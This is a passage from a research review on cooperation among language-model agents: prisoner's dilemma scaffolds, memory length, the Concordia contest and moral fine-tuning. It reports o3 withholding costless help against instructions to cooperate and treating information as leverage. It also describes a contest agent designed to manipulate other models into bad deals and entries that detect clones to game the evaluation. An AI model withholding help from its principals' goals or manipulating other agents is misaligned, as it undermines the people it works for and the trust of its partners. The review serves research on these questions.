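| Either a cooperator or a defector | 40.6 | 37.0 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Cooperator | 78.7 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
| Defector | 21.9 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Grim trigger | 31.6 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Grim trigger after two defections | 27.8 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 38.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with random errors | 46.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
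| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Defects, then plays tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Defects, then plays tit-for-tat with errors | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 46.7 |

The module helped most with partners who could be induced to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, Hypothetical Minds earned 24% more than PlanReAct and beat even OPRE. Cross and colleagues attribute this to steadier cooperation and some forgiveness, which avoided the cycles of alternating defection that the other language model agents fell into. Against partners who began by defecting, the agent first defected in return, then went back to cooperating once they cooperated. This is close to conditional cooperation, which GPT-4 did less well without the module.

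The module gave no better protection against exploitation. With the constant defector, all the language model agents earned about the same. With the partner who cooperated at first and then defected, Hypothetical Minds earned the least of the language model agents, 16% less than PlanReAct. It may have been too slow to stop cooperating after a good start, though rewards alone can't show that. Averaged over all ten kinds of partner, Hypothetical Minds earned about 8% more than PlanReAct.

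OPRE had the highest reward in eight of the ten cases, but probably not because it understood its partners better. Cross and colleagues point out that a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without any inference. They suspect that OPRE collects tokens more efficiently, whereas their own agent often walks across the map for something it could have picked up nearby. Rewards in this game therefore depend on navigation skill as well as cooperation.

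Predicting a partner's behaviour more accurately does not in itself favour cooperation. Cross and colleagues also tested Hypothetical Minds in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Against an opponent who always played rock, it earned 50.5 and PlanReAct earned 15.6, a much bigger advantage than in any of the prisoner's dilemma match-ups. The module that helps an agent find a reciprocating partner also helps it find an opponent's weakness. It led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the game was repeated and some partners rewarded cooperation.

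The scaffold's performance also depends on the model inside it. The agent did far better with GPT-4 than with the other two models tested, and in the prisoner's dilemma it did worse with Llama-3-70B than with the older GPT-3.5. Cross and colleagues tested the module's parts separately only in rock-paper-scissors, so they can't say which parts matter for cooperation.

### Agents that withhold free help

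An agent may do badly in a group because it won't help or because it can't carry out the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated these two failures by using a setting where an agent loses nothing by helping. This setting is not a true social dilemma, because an agent gains nothing by being selfish.

Ten agents running the same model work for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information are spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and it earns the same whether it helps or not. Every agent's prompt contains instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

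The obvious best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, one to request the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. When Yadav and colleagues programmed this policy directly, it completed 204.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When code made all the requests, the models only had to answer them, so a low score pointed to unwillingness to share. A low score pointed to a lack of competence when code answered the requests, because the models then only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The researchers also tested two remedies. One added the three-step policy to the prompt as an explicit protocol, and the other paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value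 of a task.

The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the 204 completed with perfect play. The last two columns adjust each model's unaided score by the percentage changes that Yadav and colleagues report.

| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
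| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 76.9 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 30.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

OpenAI's o3 was the most clearly unwilling to help. It completed 95% of the possible tasks when others' help was guaranteed and 15% when it had to help others. Consistent with this, Yadav and colleagues found explicit mentions of withholding or leverage in 39% of its written thoughts, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. They acknowledge that such thoughts may not have caused the choices.

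The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It completed half of the possible tasks unaided but only 17% when code made its requests. Its score should not have fallen if automation had only removed a source of mistakes. o3-mini also didn't seem unwilling to share, since it answered about 95% of the requests it received in the unaided game. Automatic requests may have changed the situation in some other way, for example by sending each agent too many messages. GPT-5-mini's score fell by half under the same change, so how unwilling it was to share is also uncertain, although it answered only 45% of requests in the unaided game.

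Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. Their results support the claim about bonuses fairly well, since the bonus almost tripled o3's output and barely affected the two models that already shared freely. The claim about protocols is doubtful. The protocol doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, which was highly competent when code answered its requests, but added only 4 and 6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models with the worst competence scores.

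A likely reason is that the protocol covers both problems. One of its three steps tells the agent to send information to anyone who asks, so an agent that was holding out for a trade is now directly instructed not to. "Cooperate with the other agents" left GPT-5-mini much more room to treat the exchange as a negotiation than "send information to agents who requested it" does. This is encouraging for developers, since adding three lines to a prompt is easier than paying agents. The bonus changes the payoffs, which makes it closer to the mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues tested than to a scaffold.

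A protocol may not have the same effect in a real dilemma. An agent that sends information on request loses nothing here, even if its partners never send any back. In a prisoner's dilemma, an equally simple instruction to cooperate when asked would produce an agent that anyone could exploit.

Yadav and colleagues also hid the other agents' earnings and the public messages, and removed each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. This more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, from a very low base, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 49%, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. The researchers suspect that seeing others' earnings made some models competitive. But they removed all three kinds of information together, so the gains might equally have come from removing the agents' record of their own thoughts.

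### When a longer memory reduces cooperation

Scaffolds so commonly include a record of past play that researchers rarely test its effect. An agent needs some memory to cooperate conditionally, but tit-for-tat needs only the last round. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how models behave when they can see a much longer history.

The experiments used the four games from CoopEval and seven open-weight models. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds. The prompt instructed them to maximise their long-run total and gave a 99% chance of another round after each one. That is far above the 50% threshold for the prisoner's dilemma, so the models had a very strong incentive to keep a partner's goodwill. The researchers varied only how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80, and ran each combination three times.

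GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, shows most clearly how cooperation can fall as a model sees more past rounds. When it gave its moves without written reasoning, it cooperated in 99.1% of prisoner's dilemma moves with one past round in view, 85.4% with five, 58.9% with ten and 25.3% with 80. Its average payoff fell from almost the level of full cooperation to a little above that of constant defection. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, cooperation fell sooner, to 36.2% with five rounds and 20.6% with 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 100% of the time with any amount of history from one round to 80, with or without written reasoning.

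Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cases of the "memory curse" when models reason in writing. These include Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8% with two rounds to 34.8% with 80. The full results for the trust game show much larger drops for other models.

| Model | Reasoning, 2 rounds | Reasoning, 80 rounds | No reasoning, 2 rounds | No reasoning, 80 rounds |
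|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 7.3% | 90.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 42.7% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 20.6% |

Removing memory altogether doesn't solve the problem. When these models had no history but reasoned in writing, none cooperated more than 15% of the time in the trust game. Most did best with a short history. CoopEval showed its models three past rounds, so its fairly good results for repetition may depend on that number.

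Liu and colleagues explain the decline by how long a defection stays in view. Eventually one player defects, perhaps at random, and the other retaliates. An agent that sees only two rounds no longer sees the first defection two rounds later, while an agent that sees 80 rounds still sees it, along with every retaliation since, which makes another defection more likely. Two tit-for-tat players can end such a cycle with a single act of forgiveness, but one cooperative move has little effect when the prompt contains 80 rounds of defection and retaliation.

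To test whether cooperation collapsed because of the record's content or only its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and recovered less when more of the real history remained, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The test doesn't show whether removing evidence of defection or adding evidence of trust caused the recovery, because it did both at once. The remedy is also unsuitable for deployment as it stands, because an agent with a falsified memory would keep trusting a partner who had repeatedly cheated it.

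The models' written reasoning suggests a loss of attention to future benefits more than a rise in suspicion. As the record grew, words about trust and sustained cooperation became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. The reasoning contained more language about the long term in the combinations of model and game where cooperation survived. Word counts are a crude measure, and models that are going to cooperate would naturally write more about cooperation, so this correlation doesn't show whether the language or the decision to cooperate came first.

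Another possible remedy is to stop the model from reasoning in writing. At 80 rounds, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 6.9% to 100%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's in the traveler's dilemma from 8.0% to 85.2%. But it made GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-12B less cooperative in the trust game. In the public goods game at 80 rounds, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

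Gemma-3-12B's perfect record in the prisoner's dilemma also looks less impressive because, without reasoning, the model cooperated 99.9% of the time even when it could see no history. It can't have been responding to its partner's behaviour in that case. It seems to have had a fixed answer for each game, cooperation in one and defection in another. Such an agent avoids the memory curse because it ignores its memory, and a defector could probably exploit it indefinitely.

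The same worry applies to an experiment in which agents that saw two rounds of history played with agents that saw 80. The agents with the short memory cooperated more. In three-player public goods games, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory contributed 33 percentage points more often than its two long-memory partners. Liu and colleagues describe this as resilience under pressure, but the partners benefited from the forgiving agent's contributions without contributing as much themselves. A short memory helps two forgiving agents keep cooperating, but it leaves a forgiving agent open to exploitation by other kinds of partners.

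Finally, the researchers changed the model itself to test whether reasoning about the future sustains cooperation. They trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game, selected because they focused on long-term consequences. The adapter raised cooperation at every history length in all four games, including the three not used in training. These are the results with 80 rounds in view.

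| Game | Original Mistral-7B | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The model can't simply have memorised an answer, because the cooperative action is labelled differently in the traveler's dilemma than in the training examples. It performed about as well as before on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding. The transfer to the traveler's dilemma was less reliable than it appears from the table, because 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into defection at some other history lengths.

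What the model learned is less clear. Liu and colleagues selected the adapter's training examples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to consider its long-run payoff, or it may have learned that arguments of this kind end with the cooperative option, whatever that option is called. Either would produce the self-play scores in the table. Against a partner who starts to defect, an agent that considers its long-run payoff should stop cooperating, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

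## The Concordia Contest: scaffolds tested in unseen situations

Piatti, Cross, Yadav and their colleagues each tested their own additions in games they had chosen. A designer who knows the test may build an agent that suits it, even unintentionally. One remedy is to have one group write the scaffolds and another choose the situations.

In late 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, joined researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities to run a contest of this kind for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model Google released in 2024, and the teams could change only the scaffold.

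### One model, 25 scaffolds

Concordia is Google DeepMind's open-source software for simulations in which language models play characters. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes each agent as a collection of components, pieces of code that can call the model. When the agent has to act, its context components each contribute some text. For example, one might retrieve relevant memories, while another prompts the model with "What kind of person am I?" and passes on the answer. A single acting component then combines this text and returns one action.

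One entrant's code repository, *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025), describes a scaffold of this kind. Its components fetch the ten most relevant memories, summarise the past 24 hours, track how trustworthy each of the other agents has been and supply advice on negotiation. The model then lists its options and considers which is best.

The organisers capped the number of model calls per step and the length of prompts and replies, so no team could win by using more computation. They also gave each character its own memories, personality and social position, which the teams did not know in advance, so the same scaffold had to work for many different characters.

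### Five situations and a language-model referee

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then choose moves in small games, including the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may unexpectedly be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or go to work |
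| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side |

The strike is the closest of these to a public goods game. Suppose, with invented figures, that four workers earn 2 coins a day over a five-day week, and strikers earn nothing on the day they strike. If at least three strike on the first day, the boss doubles the wage for the other four days.

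| Other workers who strike | Weekly earnings from striking | Weekly earnings from working |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 8 | 10 |
| Two | 16 | 10 |
| Three | 16 | 18 |

Each worker gets 16 coins if everyone strikes and 10 if nobody does, but a worker who keeps working while the other three strike gets 18. Forecasting what the others will do helps here, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because striking benefits a worker only if their participation decides the outcome. An agent has to find out who is committed and persuade the hesitant. It may also have to make life unpleasant for strike-breakers.

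The agents describe their actions in ordinary language. An agent playing a worker might write that she goes to the factory gate and urges a colleague to join her. A program called the game master determines what happens next, sends each character a description of what they observe, and calculates the scores. Like the agents, it combines code with calls to a language model.

This referee lets agents try actions that nobody programmed, but it can make mistakes. Concordia's *Changelog* (2024) lists changes to make the game master stop inventing direct quotes and equivocate less. In mid-November, as the teams were finishing their agents, the developers also fixed a bug that had hidden some outcomes from some players. The referee seems to have run on Gemma 2 9B too, since Smith and colleagues name it as the only model needed to reproduce their results. An agent could therefore lose points because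 a small model misinterpreted a sensible plan.

### Residents, visitors and held-out scenarios

Smith and colleagues tested each entry in groups that mixed copies of it with background players written by the organisers. Copies of the entry were the majority in a resident test and the minority in a visitor test. With five factory workers, for example, a resident test might have four copies and one background player, and a visitor test might have one copy and four background players.

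The resident test is close to self-play, except that a background player may try to take advantage of the group. It shows whether cooperation between copies survives such attempts. The visitor test shows whether an agent can recognise how the others already cooperate and fit in. The organisers gave the background players recognisable human habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation.

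Two entries tried to work out which test they were in. Sherlock looked for copies of itself and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any, and Secret AIgent had a similar clone detector that encouraged identical agents to cooperate. Sherlock came 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th, although detecting clones seems like a good way to game the contest.

During a development phase of about two months, teams could submit an agent once a day to be scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 held-out scenarios with new background players. These scenarios changed the time, place and number of players but came from the same five situations, so agents did not face any kind of dilemma that their designers had never considered.

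The organisers' announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024* (Cooperative AI Foundation), defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But the ranking counted only what each agent earned for itself. Smith and colleagues justify this by saying they designed most scenarios so that an agent can do well only by finding gains for both sides. They also added some uncooperative partners to the held-out set to test whether agents could protect their own interests.

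A middling score can therefore mean either that the agent cooperated with everyone and lost heavily to a few exploiters, or that it stayed safe and missed good deals. In a published haggling transcript that illustrates the problem, a merchant called Maeve claims to have paid two coins each for some bruised apples, offers them at one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter. If her claim is true, she is selling at a loss. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise her behaviour, and the summary praised her flexibility and cooperative intent.

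### Scores and the baseline

To compare scenarios with different payoffs, Smith and colleagues rescaled each agent's earnings:

score = (points earned − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The average score was 0.426, which does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. The scale also differs from CoopEval's, where 0 meant that everyone defected and 1 that everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, payoffs run from 0 to 3, so two steady defectors would score 0.33 on the contest's scale and two steady cooperators 0.67. An average of 0.426 in that game would be closer to mutual defection. However, the contest's scenarios varied a lot, and the average in one of them was close to 0.9.

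The more useful comparison is with the "rational agent", a baseline that the organisers supplied and that is itself a scaffold. The *Changelog* records the addition of a "rational agent factory and its components" in June 2024. A factory is code that assembles an agent from ready-made parts. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) describes Concordia's original approach, in which an agent asks what a person like itself would do in a situation like this one. The name "rational agent" suggests more emphasis on choosing whatever best serves a goal, but Smith and colleagues do not give its prompts.

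The baseline came 16th out of 26. The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, likewise reports that 15 entries beat the organisers' best preset agent. Many of those leads were small. When Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for scenario difficulty, only five entries were clearly better than the baseline. Most of the rest were about as good or clearly worse. With 25 comparisons, chance would produce about one apparent difference in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain all five.

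Some teams may also have practised against a weaker baseline agent than the one in the final ranking, if late changes to Concordia affected that agent. Final submissions were due on 19 November. Version 1.8.9 of Concordia, which Smith and colleagues cite for the contest, came out on 25 November, and its changes included improvements to "a few baseline agents" and alternative versions of the rational agent.

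None of the published rankings includes Gemma 2 9B with little or no scaffold. The contest therefore compares custom scaffolds with a ready-made one but cannot show how much either adds to the bare model. The *Changelog* describes an existing agent that only observes and recalls relevant memories, which would have been a suitable control.

### How the order changed with the partners

Smith and colleagues ranked the entries mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Whichever of two agents does better in a comparison counts as the winner, and ratings rise and fall accordingly. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

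1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

MegaMind led after the held-out scenarios with 1588 points, against 1477 for the baseline. That gap implies that MegaMind would beat the baseline about 65% of the time. It led the fifth-place entry by only 26 points, which implies a 54% chance of beating it. The sixth-place entry missed the final by only four points.

In the final, the top five and the baseline played with one another instead of with the organisers' characters.

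| Agent | Elo with background players | Rank of 26 | Elo in the final | Rank of 6 | Rank in the final by three other voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 | 6 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 | 4 |

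MegaMind fell from first place to last, below a baseline that 15 entries had beaten. The winner was taehun_cgcal, written by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University.

MegaMind would have lost some points even if it had played equally well, because Elo ratings average 1500 within each group and the weak entries had left. But this doesn't explain why it dropped below the other finalists. Its earlier lead may have been partly luck, since whichever of five nearly equal agents ranks first has probably had some. Its design may also have suited the organisers' characters. MegaMind read the history of play and chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, which should be easier when they have fixed habits than when they are adapting too.

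MegaMind's last place also depends on the ranking method. Smith and colleagues applied three voting rules that treat the results as ballots and the agents as candidates. Copeland's method, the simplest, gives an agent a point for every rival it beats in a majority of comparisons. MegaMind gets two points, for beating super_agent and the baseline, while the baseline gets none. An agent can have the lowest Elo rating and still come fourth under Copeland's method if it narrowly beats two rivals and loses badly to the other three. MegaMind's Elo rating is also only 26 points below the baseline's.

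The first three places in the final were the same under every rule, which makes them the most secure result of the contest. But those agents reached the final because the earlier round used Elo. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, would have missed the final under Ranked Pairs, another voting rule, which would have put it eighth with the background players. It would also have missed the final under an experimental method that treats every run as a separate election, which would have put it 13th. Iterative Maximal Lotteries, another rule, would have excluded the loss-aversion agent, which finished third.

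### What the strongest entries did

Cha describes taehun_cgcal as looking for common ground with the other agents "while not forgetting personal expected profit". The second-placed fluffyagent inferred a picture of the situation and the other agents from its observations, consulted a "trusted advisor" prompt based on game theory, and then combined the results to choose an action. The loss-aversion agent had the model score each possible action's loss from 0 to 10, then took the action with the smallest expected loss.

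Several strong entries aimed to avoid losses. Smith and colleagues mention caution about risk in their descriptions of both super_agent, which ranked third with the background players, and larg_best_option_agent, which ranked sixth. Such caution may be a sensible way to cooperate with strangers, because it limits what an exploiter can take. However, another entry with "loss_aversion" in its name ranked 18th, just below the baseline, so aiming to avoid losses was not enough to rank highly.

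Modelling other agents' minds had similarly mixed results. Like the Hypothetical Minds scaffold, super_agent and fluffyagent inferred what other agents were thinking or trying to do. Synthetic ToM did this too, and also tried to deduce the payoffs, but came tenth. Entries that focused on emotion or kindness tended to do worse. J7_se7en, which asked the model questions about feelings, social standing and group dynamics, came last, and an entry named FairAltruisticV2 came 21st.

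These scaffolds differed from one another in dozens of ways, and Smith and colleagues did not remove parts one at a time to see which mattered. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that agents should look after their own interests while seeking agreement. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that Concordia makes such tests straightforward, because a researcher can swap one component and keep the rest.

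Programming skill may also have strongly affected the results. In a survey of twenty teams after the contest, those who rated themselves higher at programming tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between skill and rank (rank 1 being the best). Teams who rated themselves higher at game theory tended to finish slightly lower, with a correlation of +0.20. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but if code quality affected the scores, the contest measured it as well as the designers' ideas about cooperation.

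One entry, peace_agent, was designed to manipulate other agents. Its designers describe an "adversarial strategy" of repeating other agents' stated actions back to them with selective changes, to exploit the way language models pick up patterns from their prompts. They also wrongly call the contest "zero-sum". No agent with that name appears in the rankings, so it is unclear how well the strategy worked. Because the contest rewarded individual earnings, an agent that can manipulate Gemma 2 9B into bad deals may earn more than an honest one, and the ranking would count that as cooperative skill.

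### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each situation with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues then estimated that five of these labels each lowered the average agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The last, also called norm enforcement, means noticing when someone fails to cooperate and responding in a way that discourages that behaviour in them or in others.

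These findings fit the strike example. If two workers are already striking and an agent persuades a third to join, the new striker gains 6 coins and each of the other three gains 8, for a group total of 30. But if an agent can't discourage strike-breaking, cooperation will break down.

The labels are too coarse to show that persuasion itself was the difficulty. The organisers applied "persuasion" to every situation except haggling, so the estimate for persuasion largely compares haggling with everything else. Haggling also differs from the other situations in having fewer people, a single number to agree on and an obvious end point. Similarly, "coordination" applied only to the pub and "following conventions" only to the reality show. The rescaling also makes a situation look harder if players could rarely reach its highest possible score.

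Smith and colleagues also estimated a profile of abilities for each agent. The top agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents stood out as weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The researchers inferred these abilities from scores and did not measure how often an agent changed anyone's mind, so a high persuasion estimate may mean little more than that the agent did well in scenarios other than haggling.

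The teams' accounts are more direct evidence of what went wrong. In the survey, teams often described agents whose actions did not match what the agents had just said. An agent that promises to strike and then goes to work will struggle to persuade anyone the next day, even with good arguments.

### Did the scaffolds overfit?

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted, adapting to the public scenarios in ways that did not help elsewhere.

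A scaffold can overfit even though nobody trains the model, because its designer tries prompt changes and keeps those that raise the score. Teams made 878 submission attempts during the contest, about 35 for each final entry. They also watched the public leaderboard and adjusted their agents to follow the leaders, and a few disguised their agents' names to make copying harder.

Selection alone can make a team's score fall on new scenarios. Suppose a team submits 35 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 0.05. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 0.10 above its true level. If the team enters that version, its score will probably drop by about 0.10 on new scenarios, even though nothing in the scaffold is specific to the old ones.

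The evaluation may also have been harder. The public scenarios had cooperative background players, whereas some of the held-out ones did not. Participants also reported that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. The software kept changing too. According to the *Changelog*, the village alliance was added on 19 October, and an earlier update changed how a widely used memory component chose what to retrieve.

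Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the baseline and the final entries on both sets of scenarios, with the same model and code. Harder scenarios should lower all the scores, but overfitting should lower the entries' scores more than the baseline's, because designers had tuned the entries to the public set. Smith and colleagues publish no such comparison, so the participants' reports show that development scores predicted final scores poorly, but not why.

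### One small model and 14 scenarios

The uncertainty that Smith and colleagues report for the average score is small (±0.005) because they ran many simulations, but it does not account for the choice of scenarios. If average scores varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, a different set of 14 scenarios could easily shift the overall average by 0.05, ten times the reported uncertainty. The ranking might also change, since the leading entries had close scores.

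Using one model made the contest fair but left open whether the same scaffolds would help a stronger one. Smith and colleagues blame the model itself for many failures, such as agents losing track of their goals. A stronger model might follow a three-stage scaffold more reliably and gain more from it. It might equally work out the other agents' intentions without being told to, so the scaffold would add little. Cross and colleagues' scaffold did much better with GPT-4 than with weaker models, which favours the view that stronger models gain more, but their agent faced a different task.

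Smith and colleagues have released the scenarios and the entries' code, so other researchers can run the same 25 scaffolds with a stronger model and see whether the ranking changes. That would be a fair test of the existing entries, because their designers finished them before seeing the held-out scenarios. New entries would need new scenarios, since their designers could tune them on the released ones.

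## Fine-tuning a model toward a moral preference

The Concordia teams could not change the weights of Gemma 2 9B, so their agents' values came from prompts and Google's original training. Fine-tuning can build a preference into the model itself, so it does not depend on an instruction that the next developer might leave out. Liu and colleagues raised cooperation by training an adapter for Mistral-7B, but it was unclear what the model had learned to value. Two other research groups began with a preference written as a formula, so we can check their agents' choices against it.

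### Rewarding moral moves

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a much smaller relative of the contest's model. The smaller model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and learned from a reward after each move. Its partner was tit-for-tat in some runs and another language model in others.

Developers usually align models using people's judgements of which of two answers is better, which leaves the underlying values implicit. Tennant and colleagues instead wrote the values into the reward and compared four versions of that reward.

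| Reward | What the agent receives each round |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Its own points |
| Rule-based ("deontological") | −ξ if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Welfare-based ("utilitarian") | Its own points plus its partner's points |
| Own payoff and rule | Its own points, minus ξ if it breaks the rule |

Here ξ is a fixed penalty. The agent also lost reward for any reply that was not a legal move.

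The names come from moral philosophy. In deontological ethics, whether an act is right depends on whether it follows a rule, in this case "do not betray someone who has just cooperated". In utilitarianism, it depends on the act's effect on everyone's welfare.

The agent with the welfare-based reward learned to always cooperate. The agent with the rule-based reward learned to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated, and it mostly defected against one who had just defected.

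### How exploitable the trained agents are

The welfare-based agent is completely exploitable, and more training would not help, because its reward counts a partner's points as much as its own. Cooperating therefore earns it more reward than defecting, even against a partner that always defects. The goal of maximising combined points, described earlier, has the same effect.

The rule-based agent is much better protected. Suppose that it always cooperates after a cooperation, and cooperates after a defection with probability f. With the payoffs used earlier, a partner who always defects earns a long-run average of

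3f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 2f

points per round, compared with 2 for steady cooperation. Constant defection therefore pays only if f is above 1/2. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 1.5 + f on average, which gives the same threshold. An agent that mostly defects after a defection is below it.

However, the rule does not explain why this agent retaliates, because its reward after an opponent's defection is zero whether it retaliates or forgives. Tit-for-tat also defects only when the agent has defected first, so an agent that has learned to keep the rule gets little practice responding to defection. The retaliation may be left over from the original model. If so, a different model trained with the same reward might forgive every defection and be as easy to exploit as the welfare-based agent.

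When the reward combines the rule with the agent's own payoff, the agent has a reason to retaliate. If each round is considered separately, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. After the partner cooperates, any penalty above 1 point outweighs that gain, so the agent should cooperate. After the partner defects, there is no penalty, so the agent should defect. The combined reward therefore favours tit-for-tat, although neither part does so alone.

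### Undoing selfish training

Developers will often start with a model already trained for another purpose, such as winning negotiations. Tennant and colleagues tested a simple version of this situation. They first trained a model on its own payoff until it developed a selfish strategy, then continued training it with a moral reward. The model unlearned the selfish strategy.

This is evidence that earlier selfish training can be reversed, but the test was easy. The selfish behavior was recent and narrow, and the researchers removed it in the same game where the model had learned it. A model trained to bargain hard in thousands of different situations may not change so readily. A later developer who rewards an agent only for its own payoff could also presumably undo the moral training just as easily.

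### Did the agents learn a principle or a move?

In the prisoner's dilemma, "maximise the total payoff" and "always cooperate" lead to the same move in every round, so training in that game alone can't show which rule a model has learned.

Tennant and colleagues therefore tried the trained agents in four other two-player games:

- In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is costly.
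- In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.
- In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.
- In defective coordination, both do best by choosing the action that counts as defection.

The last game best separates the two explanations. A model that adds up the players' points should switch to defecting there, while one that has only learned to cooperate will keep cooperating and get a poor result for everyone.

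Tennant and colleagues conclude that certain moral strategies carried over to other games. This limited claim calls for caution because they also found that the agents' choices were sensitive to the words used to label the actions and the order in which the prompt listed the payoffs. Neither detail affects which choice is moral, so an agent that changes its move because of them has probably learned something about the format of the training prompts as well as, or instead of, a moral principle.

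The choice of training game may also matter. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of moral reward, found that training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player reciprocity games, and it required environments whose complexity suited the model's capability. If that holds generally, the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a poor choice for teaching a moral disposition that extends beyond games.

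### A formula for moral preference

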